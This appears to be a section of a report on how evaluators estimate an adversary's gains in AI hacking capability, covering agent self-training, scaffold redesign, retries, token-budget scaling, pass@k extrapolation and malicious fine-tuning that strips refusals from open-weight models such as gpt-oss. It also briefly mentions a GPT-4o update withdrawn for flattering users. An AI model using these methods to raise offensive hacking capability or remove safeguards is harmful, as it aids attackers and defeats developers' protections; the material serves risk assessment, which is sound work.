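More data from better models can produce clearer gains. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes fine-tuning three Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs, which improved performance by up to 11.6 percentage points. However, stronger models had produced those runs, so the Princeton study's ban on outside help would exclude them. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, it made little difference because the model had already had extensive training as a general agent.

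Selecting training runs only by whether they found the flag is also risky. A lucky guess would count as a success, and training on it could teach the model a habit that fails elsewhere. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticizes CTF-Dojo for never examining how the agent found the flag. The Princeton study selected its 33 runs by the same criterion.

### Redesigning the scaffold

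In iterative workflow refinement, Qwen also designs the agent's workflow. It reads the code and development-set scores of earlier workflows, then writes new code for the function that runs each round. A new workflow might ask the model for several possible actions and carry out only one. The researchers ran each workflow five times and kept the one with the best average score.

The second redesign reduced the number of test tasks left unsolved in a single attempt from 16.2 to 13.2. The ninth left 13.4 unsolved, so seven more iterations of the search brought no measurable improvement. Both redesigns eliminated the formatting errors that had made the original agent fail 2.9 tasks. But more runs reached the round limit, so the redesigns mainly made the agent more reliable at using its tools and probably not much better at hacking.

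The search was noisy because the designer received only one number for each workflow, its development score. The designer could use the scores to compare workflows, but not to identify which part of the code made one better.

### Comparing the methods at equal cost

To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues plotted a curve for each one, showing success on the test set against the GPU-hours used, including any preparation. They measured success as pass@k for non-stateful targets and pass@1 for stateful ones. The highest point on a method's curve within 8 GPU-hours shows what an adversary with that budget could get from the method. The curves can be read the same way for any other budget they cover.

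| Method | Preparation cost | Attempts at each test task within 8 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retries, 20 rounds each | None | Up to 33 |
| Plain retries, 50 rounds each | None | 5 |
| Prompt refinement | None | Up to 15 |
| Self-training for 5 epochs | 5.98 GPU-hours | Up to 3 more after the first evaluation |
| Workflow refinement | 2.06 GPU-hours per redesign | Up to 3 more after the first evaluation |

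Since 8 GPU-hours cost just under $36, one plain attempt at all 36 tasks costs a little over $1, or about 3 cents per task. Later attempts at the set would cost slightly less, because an attacker would skip the tasks already solved.

Self-training uses 1.68 GPU-hours to collect successful runs and 4.30 to fine-tune the model, about $27 in total, before the agent attempts any test tasks. Evaluating the new model takes another 1.12 GPU-hours. Workflow refinement needs a lot of compute because every new design must be tested on the development set. Nine redesigns would take almost 20 GPU-hours, well over the budget.

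The ranking of methods depends on the compute budget and the number of targets. The study counts all the compute used for preparation against 36 tasks, which favors methods that need no preparation.

Preparation may cost far more on realistic targets, though. *SelfOp* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves at security work, reports that some runs on CyberGym, a benchmark of flaws in real software, cost several dollars and take 30 minutes or more. Testing one new workflow five times on each of 54 tasks takes 270 runs. At $3 a run, that one redesign would cost $810, compared with about $9 in the Princeton study, and an adversary with $36 couldn't afford it.

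### What the 40% figure means

The study's best-known result is that an adversary with less than $36 can improve the agent by more than 40%. This gain is relative to a pass@1 of 0.58, so the success rate rises by about 23 percentage points or more, to at least about 0.81. The result applies to non-stateful targets and compares success over many attempts with success on a single attempt.

The table converts the paper's failure counts into success rates on the 36 test tasks. It separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of a better agent, but it doesn't compare them at equal budgets.

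| Agent | Attempts per task | Average unsolved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 rounds | 1 | 18.7 | 48% |
| Original, 20 rounds | 1 | 16.2 | 55% |
| Original, 30 rounds | 1 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Self-trained, 5 epochs | 1 | 16.8 | 53% |
| Self-trained, 10 epochs | 1 | 16.6 | 54% |
| Second redesigned workflow | 1 | 13.2 | 63% |
| Ninth redesigned workflow | 1 | 13.4 | 63% |
| Original, plain retries | 10 | 7.0 | 81% |
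| Original, prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 | 81% |

The original agent with 20 rounds solved 55% of tasks in this set of runs, while the estimate used for the retry comparison is 58%, the same as the study's baseline. These two estimates for the same agent differ by about one task, so a difference that small between other rows may not be meaningful.

Ten plain retries raise the success rate from 0.58 to almost 0.81, a relative gain of about 39%, so reporting pass@10 for the original agent would already have captured nearly all of the headline result. The result is still valid, since an attacker with a copied file can retry, and an evaluation that reports only pass@1 would badly underestimate them. But it supports a narrower claim than "self-improvement with little compute makes agents 40% better at hacking".

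The gains were much smaller against a stateful target. The best redesigned workflow in the table solved 63% of tasks in one attempt, a relative improvement of about 9% or 15%, depending on the baseline estimate. Going from 20 to 30 rounds let the agent solve roughly one more task, and the failure counts show no gain from self-training.

People who cite the study don't always distinguish the two cases. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses the 40% figure to argue for simulated networks in which AI defenders respond while the attacker operates. Such networks may well be useful, but they are stateful, so the 40% figure doesn't describe what an attacker would gain in them.

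### How far the result carries

Each of the 36 test tasks is worth almost 3 percentage points, so a few unusual tasks could change the result noticeably. The paper's confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. If the 36 were a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the choice of tasks could add an error of up to about 13 points in either direction to a score of 0.81. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because every method was tested on the same tasks.

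The tasks were also easy, and the model is now far behind the frontier. The Princeton agent solved about 3% of NYU CTF tasks in an average run, while Fan and colleagues got 30.4% from the newer open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 with a minimal scaffold. On Cybench, the Princeton agent solved about 6%, and *Co-RedTeam* reports 59.1%.

Old competition tasks may overstate every model's ability. *CTFusion* (2026) compared agents' results on NYU CTF with those in five live competitions and concluded that fixed benchmarks substantially inflate success rates. The three models tested ranked in the same order in both settings, though.

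The 40% gain also can't be used as a multiplier for other models, because the size of a relative gain depends on the starting score. A model that already solves 90% of a benchmark in one attempt can improve by at most 11% in relative terms. If a model starts at 3%, it could triple its score and still fail 91% of the tasks.

Wei and colleagues answer such objections by saying that they chose simple methods and a tiny budget on purpose, and that real adversaries could do more. This is a good defense of the study as a lower bound for this model on these tasks. Finding out how large the gains would be for a current model on difficult targets would take new experiments.

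### Tests with newer models

*CyberEvolver* closely extends the Princeton study. Fan and colleagues' agent attacks a target, and if it fails, a model summarizes the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and scores its progress. The system then rewrites the agent's strategy, its instructions for using the environment, its way of reading results, and its library of hacking knowledge. It produces several variants at once and builds on the most promising, with at most 16 attempts per target. In the Princeton study's terms, this combines prompt refinement and scaffold redesign during the attack.

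The researchers tested four models on NYU CTF and on two benchmarks of more realistic attacks. Increasing plain retries from 4 attempts to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points on average. The self-rewriting agent beat the 16 plain retries by an average of 13.6 points and used 17.5% fewer tokens. Its gains ranged from 5 to 39 points, and the largest was on a benchmark of just 33 tasks.

This is much stronger evidence for learning from failure than the Princeton result, where advice saved less than one task. The difference may be that newer models diagnose their mistakes better, or that the method is better. One comparison suggests that the method matters. With Kimi-K2.5 on NYU CTF, 16 plain retries solved 39.6% of the tasks, an agent that kept written notes on each target solved 43.2%, and the full system solved 54.7%.

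Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, are more skeptical about redesigning scaffolds (which they call "harnesses"). They tested three models on 89 general command-line tasks rather than hacking tasks, and gave every method five attempts per task. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. With a verifier, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded. Without one, each method had to choose a single final answer.

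| Method | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Independent retries | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Learning from the previous attempt | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Redesigning the scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |
| Redesigning one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Learning from the previous attempt is similar to prompt refinement, and it performed best only when the agent had a verifier. Without one, it did only slightly better than a single attempt. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that hacking is especially open to self-improvement because attackers can usually tell when they have succeeded.

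Wang and colleagues also redesigned a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the redesign. The Princeton redesign did carry over to new tasks, but mostly because it removed formatting errors, which newer models probably make less often. Redesign worked much better on long, unfamiliar video games that gave detailed feedback. Attacking a real network is also a long, unfamiliar task, but the feedback can be poor, so it's unclear which result better indicates how much redesign would help with hacking.

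Plain retries leveled off early in Fan and colleagues' tests. An assessor who followed the advice to add attempts until the score stopped rising could have stopped at about four and missed a gain of roughly 15 points. If the specified adversary can retry, the assessment should include at least one method that learns from failed attempts and compare it with plain retries using the same amount of compute.

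## Measuring how success grows with computing spent

To tell whether an agent's score has leveled off, evaluators have to measure it at many budgets and plot the success rate against computing spent. An adversary who can pay for 2 million tokens per target and one who can pay for 50 million are at different points on the same curve. The evaluation organization METR (2026) compares people and agents this way, and draws the agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's on most of today's tasks. If that is right, a rich adversary may at some point gain more by hiring another hacker than by buying more tokens.

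### Building the curve

Five researchers at AISI set out a method in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). For each run i, they record the final score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run's own curve is a single step:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The cumulative success curve is the average of these steps over all N runs:

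S(t) = (1/N) · Σ S_i(t)

On a pass-or-fail task, s_i is 1 if the agent ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. S(t) is then the share of runs that succeed within t tokens.

Suppose an agent makes five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 22 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate curve steps up to 20%, then 40%, then 60%. A test with a limit of 10 million tokens would have measured 40%.

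The evaluators get the whole curve from one set of long runs, which takes much less computing than repeating the test at every budget. They assume that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and some evaluators include this stored ("cached") text in the token count each time while others leave it out. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that when success is plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale, this choice moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. Slopes can therefore be compared between studies, but results such as "solved within 10 million tokens" may not be comparable.

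Models also differ in how well they perform with the same number of tokens. On the circuit-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### Testing for a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply a curve is still rising when the budget runs out. If y(T) is the success rate in percent at the token limit T, the slope over the last doubling is

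g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase. Growth counts as weak if g is below 1, meaning the second half of the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points.

This is a strict test, and in small samples one more success can change the result. AISI's suite of 71 CTF tasks, with five runs each, gives 355 runs per model. One success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.94, which counts as weak growth, but two give 1.87, which doesn't. In the five-run example above, the slope is zero because no run succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens, but five runs are too few to conclude much.

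A plateau can also have opposite causes. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, the older model Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because it was stuck, while Mythos Preview plateaued because it had already completed most of the steps.

Sometimes the design of the test causes the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to stop any run in which the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On three of their benchmarks, this rule ended most of the unsuccessful runs before the agent had used its full budget. A different scaffold might have stopped the agent from repeating itself.

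### Larger budgets in hacking tests

The clearest evidence that normal budgets are too small comes from hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment in which AISI and the testing firm Irregular each ran part of their own private task sets on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can hold that much text at once, so the scaffold compressed earlier work as the run went on.

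The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models improved too, but by less.

AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Even so, the growth at the top of the range doesn't appear to be due to chance. When McFadyen and colleagues applied their plateau test to AISI's CTF results, all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens.

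AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would solve about 35% with 100 million tokens and would need roughly 400 billion to reach 100%. The trend must flatten at some point because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but the measurements don't show where.

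Performance on longer attacks also improves with more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and the person running the agent needed no special skill for this.

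The 59% gain is almost certainly relative. The best model averaged 9.8 steps on the company network at 10 million tokens. A gain of 59 percentage points would add about 19 steps and bring the average to about 29, well above the 22 that the best single run completed. A relative gain of 59% would bring it to about 15.6.

The attacker gets the data only at the last step, so the average number of steps completed can rise a long way while the chance of a successful attack stays at zero. An assessor who wants the probability of a completed attack should plot it separately. More recent models do finish this range, and AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts.

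AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the steady growth. Across 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For current frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14.

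Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that not all of this should be called "inference scaling", because much of the rise comes from bigger tasks taking more work, as they do for people. This is a fair point about what drives AI progress, but it matters less for estimating what an adversary could do, because a test that stops too early misses the success either way.

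Newer models may not always gain more from extra computing. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that newer models score higher at a given budget and keep improving up to larger budgets, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The pattern probably depends on the benchmark. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models had clearly steeper curves on the CTF tasks but not on medical or general knowledge questions.

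### Where a larger budget added little

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking and compared the models' results at each benchmark's typical published budget with their results at a larger one. The last column of the table divides the models' average gain by the increase in budget, measured in factors of ten.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget → largest tested (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
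|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

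TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the budget rose by just over a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

SWE-Bench Pro showed mixed signs of a plateau, with some models still above the threshold at the limit, but its typical budget of 16 million tokens was already very large. That budget corresponds to a limit of 250 turns, while some published tests stop at 50 turns, or roughly half a million tokens. According to AISI, going from 1 to 10 million tokens improves performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Extra computing therefore helps on these tasks, but testers were already getting most of the benefit.

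HealthBench is the real exception, with almost no gain from a budget more than 600 times larger. AISI attributes this to the agents' limited ability to check their own work. Extra computing helps most when an agent can do so, for example by running code or testing an exploit, but the HealthBench agents had no tools and could only rewrite their answers. McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out that the scaffold or the AI grader hid some improvement. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that success rises as steeply with computing in biology as it does in hacking, because agents in biology often have no quick way to check an answer.

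### Feedback on each answer

In these tests, an agent could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two conditions. In one, the agent received the same neutral acknowledgment whether its answer was right or wrong. In the other, the agent was told whether its answer was correct, and the run ended as soon as it submitted a correct answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, respectively. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

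Telling the agent when it has succeeded is realistic only if the adversary could also check for success. Hackers usually can, so it was reasonable for AISI's hacking tests to give the agent this information. Someone with an unsolved expert question has no answer key, so the 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam overstate what they would gain.

The token budget also affects how useful feedback is. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares strategies on 15 hard coding tasks using the model Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, generating several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while an agent that revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent answers solved 78% and revision solved 93%. With 20,000, the strategies that used feedback solved about 98% or more. An evaluator who tested only at 1,000 tokens would have chosen the wrong strategy for an adversary with a larger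 budget.

### One long run or many short ones

An adversary with 10 million tokens can use them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the non-hacking benchmarks, counting a task as solved if any of the runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
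|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the computing budget into ten short runs instead of one long run helped most on the question-and-answer benchmarks. A real user would struggle to pick out the successful run on those benchmarks, so much of the gain would be hard to use. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison the researchers counted any answer above the median score as a success.) On the three benchmarks with tools, splitting helped only near the top of the budget range, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

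*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) helps explain why long runs matter. Successful runs on any one task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so as the token budget grows, the success rate on that task stays near zero and then climbs over a fairly narrow range. This range differs between tasks, so averaging across them gives a smooth curve. If a task usually takes 8 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will probably all fail, and so will any further runs of that length.

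An adversary can split the computing budget across several attempts only if the target allows retries. If it does, an assessor should test several ways of dividing the same total.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

Running hundreds of attempts on every task takes a lot of computing, so evaluators sometimes fit a formula to a small number of attempts and extrapolate. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Measured success rates usually rise more slowly with k than this formula implies.

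In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues added an exponent to slow the curve down:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate for one attempt, and α measures how much each extra attempt is worth. With α = 1 the attempts are independent. With a smaller α, k attempts are worth only k^α independent ones. Solving for the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate R gives

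k = [ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − p)]^(1/α)

With p = 0.05 and a target of 75%, the fraction in brackets is 27.03. If attempts were independent, the adversary would need 28 tries, rounding up. With α = 0.7 the adversary would need 112 tries, and with α = 0.65 it would need 160, so a small error in α makes a large difference to the forecast.

Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results on professional-level CTF tasks and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%, an estimate they call naive. They think a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example searching open-source code for flaws, may be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

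α is described as capturing the correlation between attempts, but a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same slowdown in success as attempts increase. Suppose an agent solves one task half the time and another once in 200 attempts, for an average of about 25% per attempt. Ten independent attempts at a single task with a 25% success rate would succeed about 95% of the time, but the average over these two tasks is only 52%, because the agent almost always fails the hard one. An assessor who sees a low α can't tell from the average alone whether the agent keeps repeating its mistakes or the benchmark contains some very hard tasks.

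The other common formula is a power law inside an exponential:

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^(−b)), with a negative and b positive

As k grows, k^(−b) shrinks toward zero, so the exponent also approaches zero and the success rate rises toward 1. Wei and colleagues print this formula with both a and b negative, which gives a curve that falls as attempts increase. They cite *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gives the formula as exp(a·k^b), without the minus sign, so both constants do have to be negative for the curve to rise toward 1. The sign error doesn't affect the Princeton measurements.

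The two formulas can agree closely on the available data and still give different forecasts. The table shows each formula fitted to the Princeton agent's results for plain retries after one and ten attempts, and checked against the result for five attempts.

| Attempts | Measured | Power law | OpenAI's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
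| 100 | not measured | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | not measured | 97% | 99.7% |

Both formulas fit to within about a point, but to reach 95% success the agent would need about 90 attempts under OpenAI's formula and about 360 under the power law. An assessor who publishes only one of these estimates leaves out a fourfold uncertainty.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where the power law comes from. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of independent attempts. The average across tasks falls more slowly because some tasks have tiny success rates and remain unsolved long after the others. They prove that this average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very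 hard cases when tested against attempts to bypass its safeguards. It gave way on every prompt tested, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks and forecast pass@k from that distribution, rather than fitting a line to the average. On simulated data, where they knew the true value of b, this reduced the relative error in b by about a factor of ten. They estimate that the method needs 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy.

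### When extrapolation fails

Both formulas rise toward 100%, so anyone who uses them assumes that the agent would eventually solve every task. Some tasks may be impossible for a given agent, and an assessor can't tell how many if the curve is still climbing when the test ends. The assessor can then report the last measured value as a lower bound, but has little basis for estimating the maximum success rate.

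Tasks with no successes are the hardest to forecast. If all 12 runs fail, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 22%, at the 95% confidence level. At 22%, an attacker would need only six attempts for a 75% chance of success.

Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts at a set of competitive programming problems helped some models but not others. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Models in the Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. With only a handful of attempts, all of these models would have scored about zero.

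Attempts will fail together for different reasons in a real attack than in a test. The value of α fitted in a test reflects the causes present there, such as a missing tool or an error the model keeps repeating. In a real attack, defenders may fix the flaw or block the attacker after a few attempts, so that all later ones fail. An attacker may also do better than the formula predicts by changing the prompt or scaffold between attempts.

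Extra successes are of little use to an adversary who can't tell which attempts succeeded. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics questions up to 10,000 times each. The share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But when the researchers chose one answer per question, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers to multiple-choice biology questions did not improve gpt-oss's score.

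Even in hacking, success is easier to verify on a CTF task than against many real targets. An attacker who copies a database may not know whether it is real or a decoy. In that case, retrying would help less than a pass@k curve suggests.

AISI lists forecasting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question and says it is developing methods. An assessor can test a formula before relying on it by fitting it to the first tenth of the attempts and comparing its forecast with the results of the rest. If the forecast is inaccurate over that range, it is unlikely to be more accurate at ten times the largest budget tested.

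## Training the model as an adversary would

Extra attempts and larger token budgets don't change the model, but an adversary who has the weights can retrain it. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore needs to know how dangerous retraining could make the model. In malicious fine-tuning, evaluators retrain the model themselves before release and measure the result. OpenAI introduced the term in its August 2025 study of gpt-oss.

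### Why published weights need a different test

Developers of earlier open models often reported refusal rates on unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that these rates apply only to the released version of a model, which a determined attacker has no reason to leave unchanged.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can switch off the filters that check its inputs and outputs, because those filters run outside the model. Refusals are built into the model, but further training can remove them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

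Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred training steps when someone other than their inventors attacks them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defenses on four small open models by continuing the same attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The defenses still helped somewhat, since one kept harmfulness low on one model and some attacks also damaged the model's general ability.

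A developer also can't take back weights it has released. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey.

The developer therefore has to run the test before release, on the versions of the model that other people could make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in rules that allow such releases.

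### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They covered biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from dangerous in that area and modest extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers tested this version separately, which helps distinguish refusal from lack of ability.

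For biology, they trained the model to answer questions using a web browser. They combined public and in-house question sets with new examples that targeted the model's weakest skill, which was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. They kept a set of professional-level CTF tasks for the final test, and also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

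The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas, so if the retrained gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

### Biology scores rose

The table shows how gpt-oss compared with the other models after the biology training. The last row averages four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

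| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly above all three |
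| SecureBio's tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Training made the most visible difference on the long-answer test, where the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. An adversary can do both fairly cheaply, so much of the gain probably doesn't require a seven-figure budget.

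The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and none involved laboratory work.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. To see whether this helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction. The two did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues contrast this with other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and suggest that the details of the filtering matter. A developer who relies on filtering should therefore retrain the filtered model as an adversary would and test it, instead of assuming that the knowledge is gone.

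### Hacking scores barely moved

On the professional CTF tasks, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

The researchers then tried other methods. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a stronger internal model, and they had gpt-oss propose several next actions and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

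According to Wallace and colleagues, one reason for the contrast with biology is that the changes that helped there could do little for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task. The retrained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing produced helpful information only 4% of the time.

Second, most failures came from weak general skills as an agent. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. It had received extensive training in such skills before release, so the researchers weren't surprised that further training on hacking tasks added little.

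This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that an adversary would have faced the same limits. A better scaffold can fix some of these faults without any training. For example, Kang and colleagues roughly doubled a newer open model's score on browser-engine attacks by preventing it from stopping early. OpenAI's researchers list their simple scaffolds as a limitation of the study, and note that other teams have improved hacking agents by having them delegate parts of a task.

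The scores of zero on the cyber ranges are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't carry out a full attack in this setup, but they don't show whether training brought the model any closer. Showing that would have required a count of completed steps, like the one AISI uses on its ranges.

The researchers acknowledge other reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't continue the model's original training to try to restore the biology that had been filtered out. An adversary may have sources of training material that OpenAI didn't use. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of safeguarded closed models can help make open models more capable of harm.

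The study's scores are therefore better read as what one strong team achieved with one set of methods than as the "worst case" in its title. The study plots a biology score against the number of training steps but doesn't include the cost of those steps, so an assessor can't tell what an adversary with $10,000 would get. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each training run. A developer could do the same in a malicious fine-tuning test and publish the computing cost of reaching each point. The resulting curve would cover adversaries with many different budgets instead of just one.

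### Why the Princeton result looks so different

Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent by more than 40% for under $36, but OpenAI modeled an adversary with a seven-figure budget and got almost no improvement from training. These results conflict much less than they seem to.

Most of the difference comes from retries. The Princeton figure compares many attempts by the improved agent with one attempt by the original. OpenAI gave gpt-oss the same number of attempts before and after training, apparently 12 per task, judging by how the researchers calculated their margins of error. Retries therefore raised both scores and didn't count as a gain from training. The improvement from retries was also slow, with gpt-oss needing an estimated 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional tasks.

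Training wasn't the main source of improvement in hacking in either study. Wei and colleagues report that an agent trained for five epochs on its own successes beat the original on new tasks, although their failure counts don't show that gain when the agent gets only one attempt. They rated prompt refinement as the method with the highest risk potential. OpenAI found little improvement in hacking from a much more ambitious training program.

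The Princeton agent also had more room for easy gains. It used an older and weaker model on tasks written for high school students, and a redesigned scaffold helped mainly by eliminating formatting errors. OpenAI started with a model that had already been trained extensively as an agent and tested it on much harder tasks. A redesigned scaffold might have helped gpt-oss too, since it sometimes struggled with its tools, but OpenAI didn't test one in any depth.

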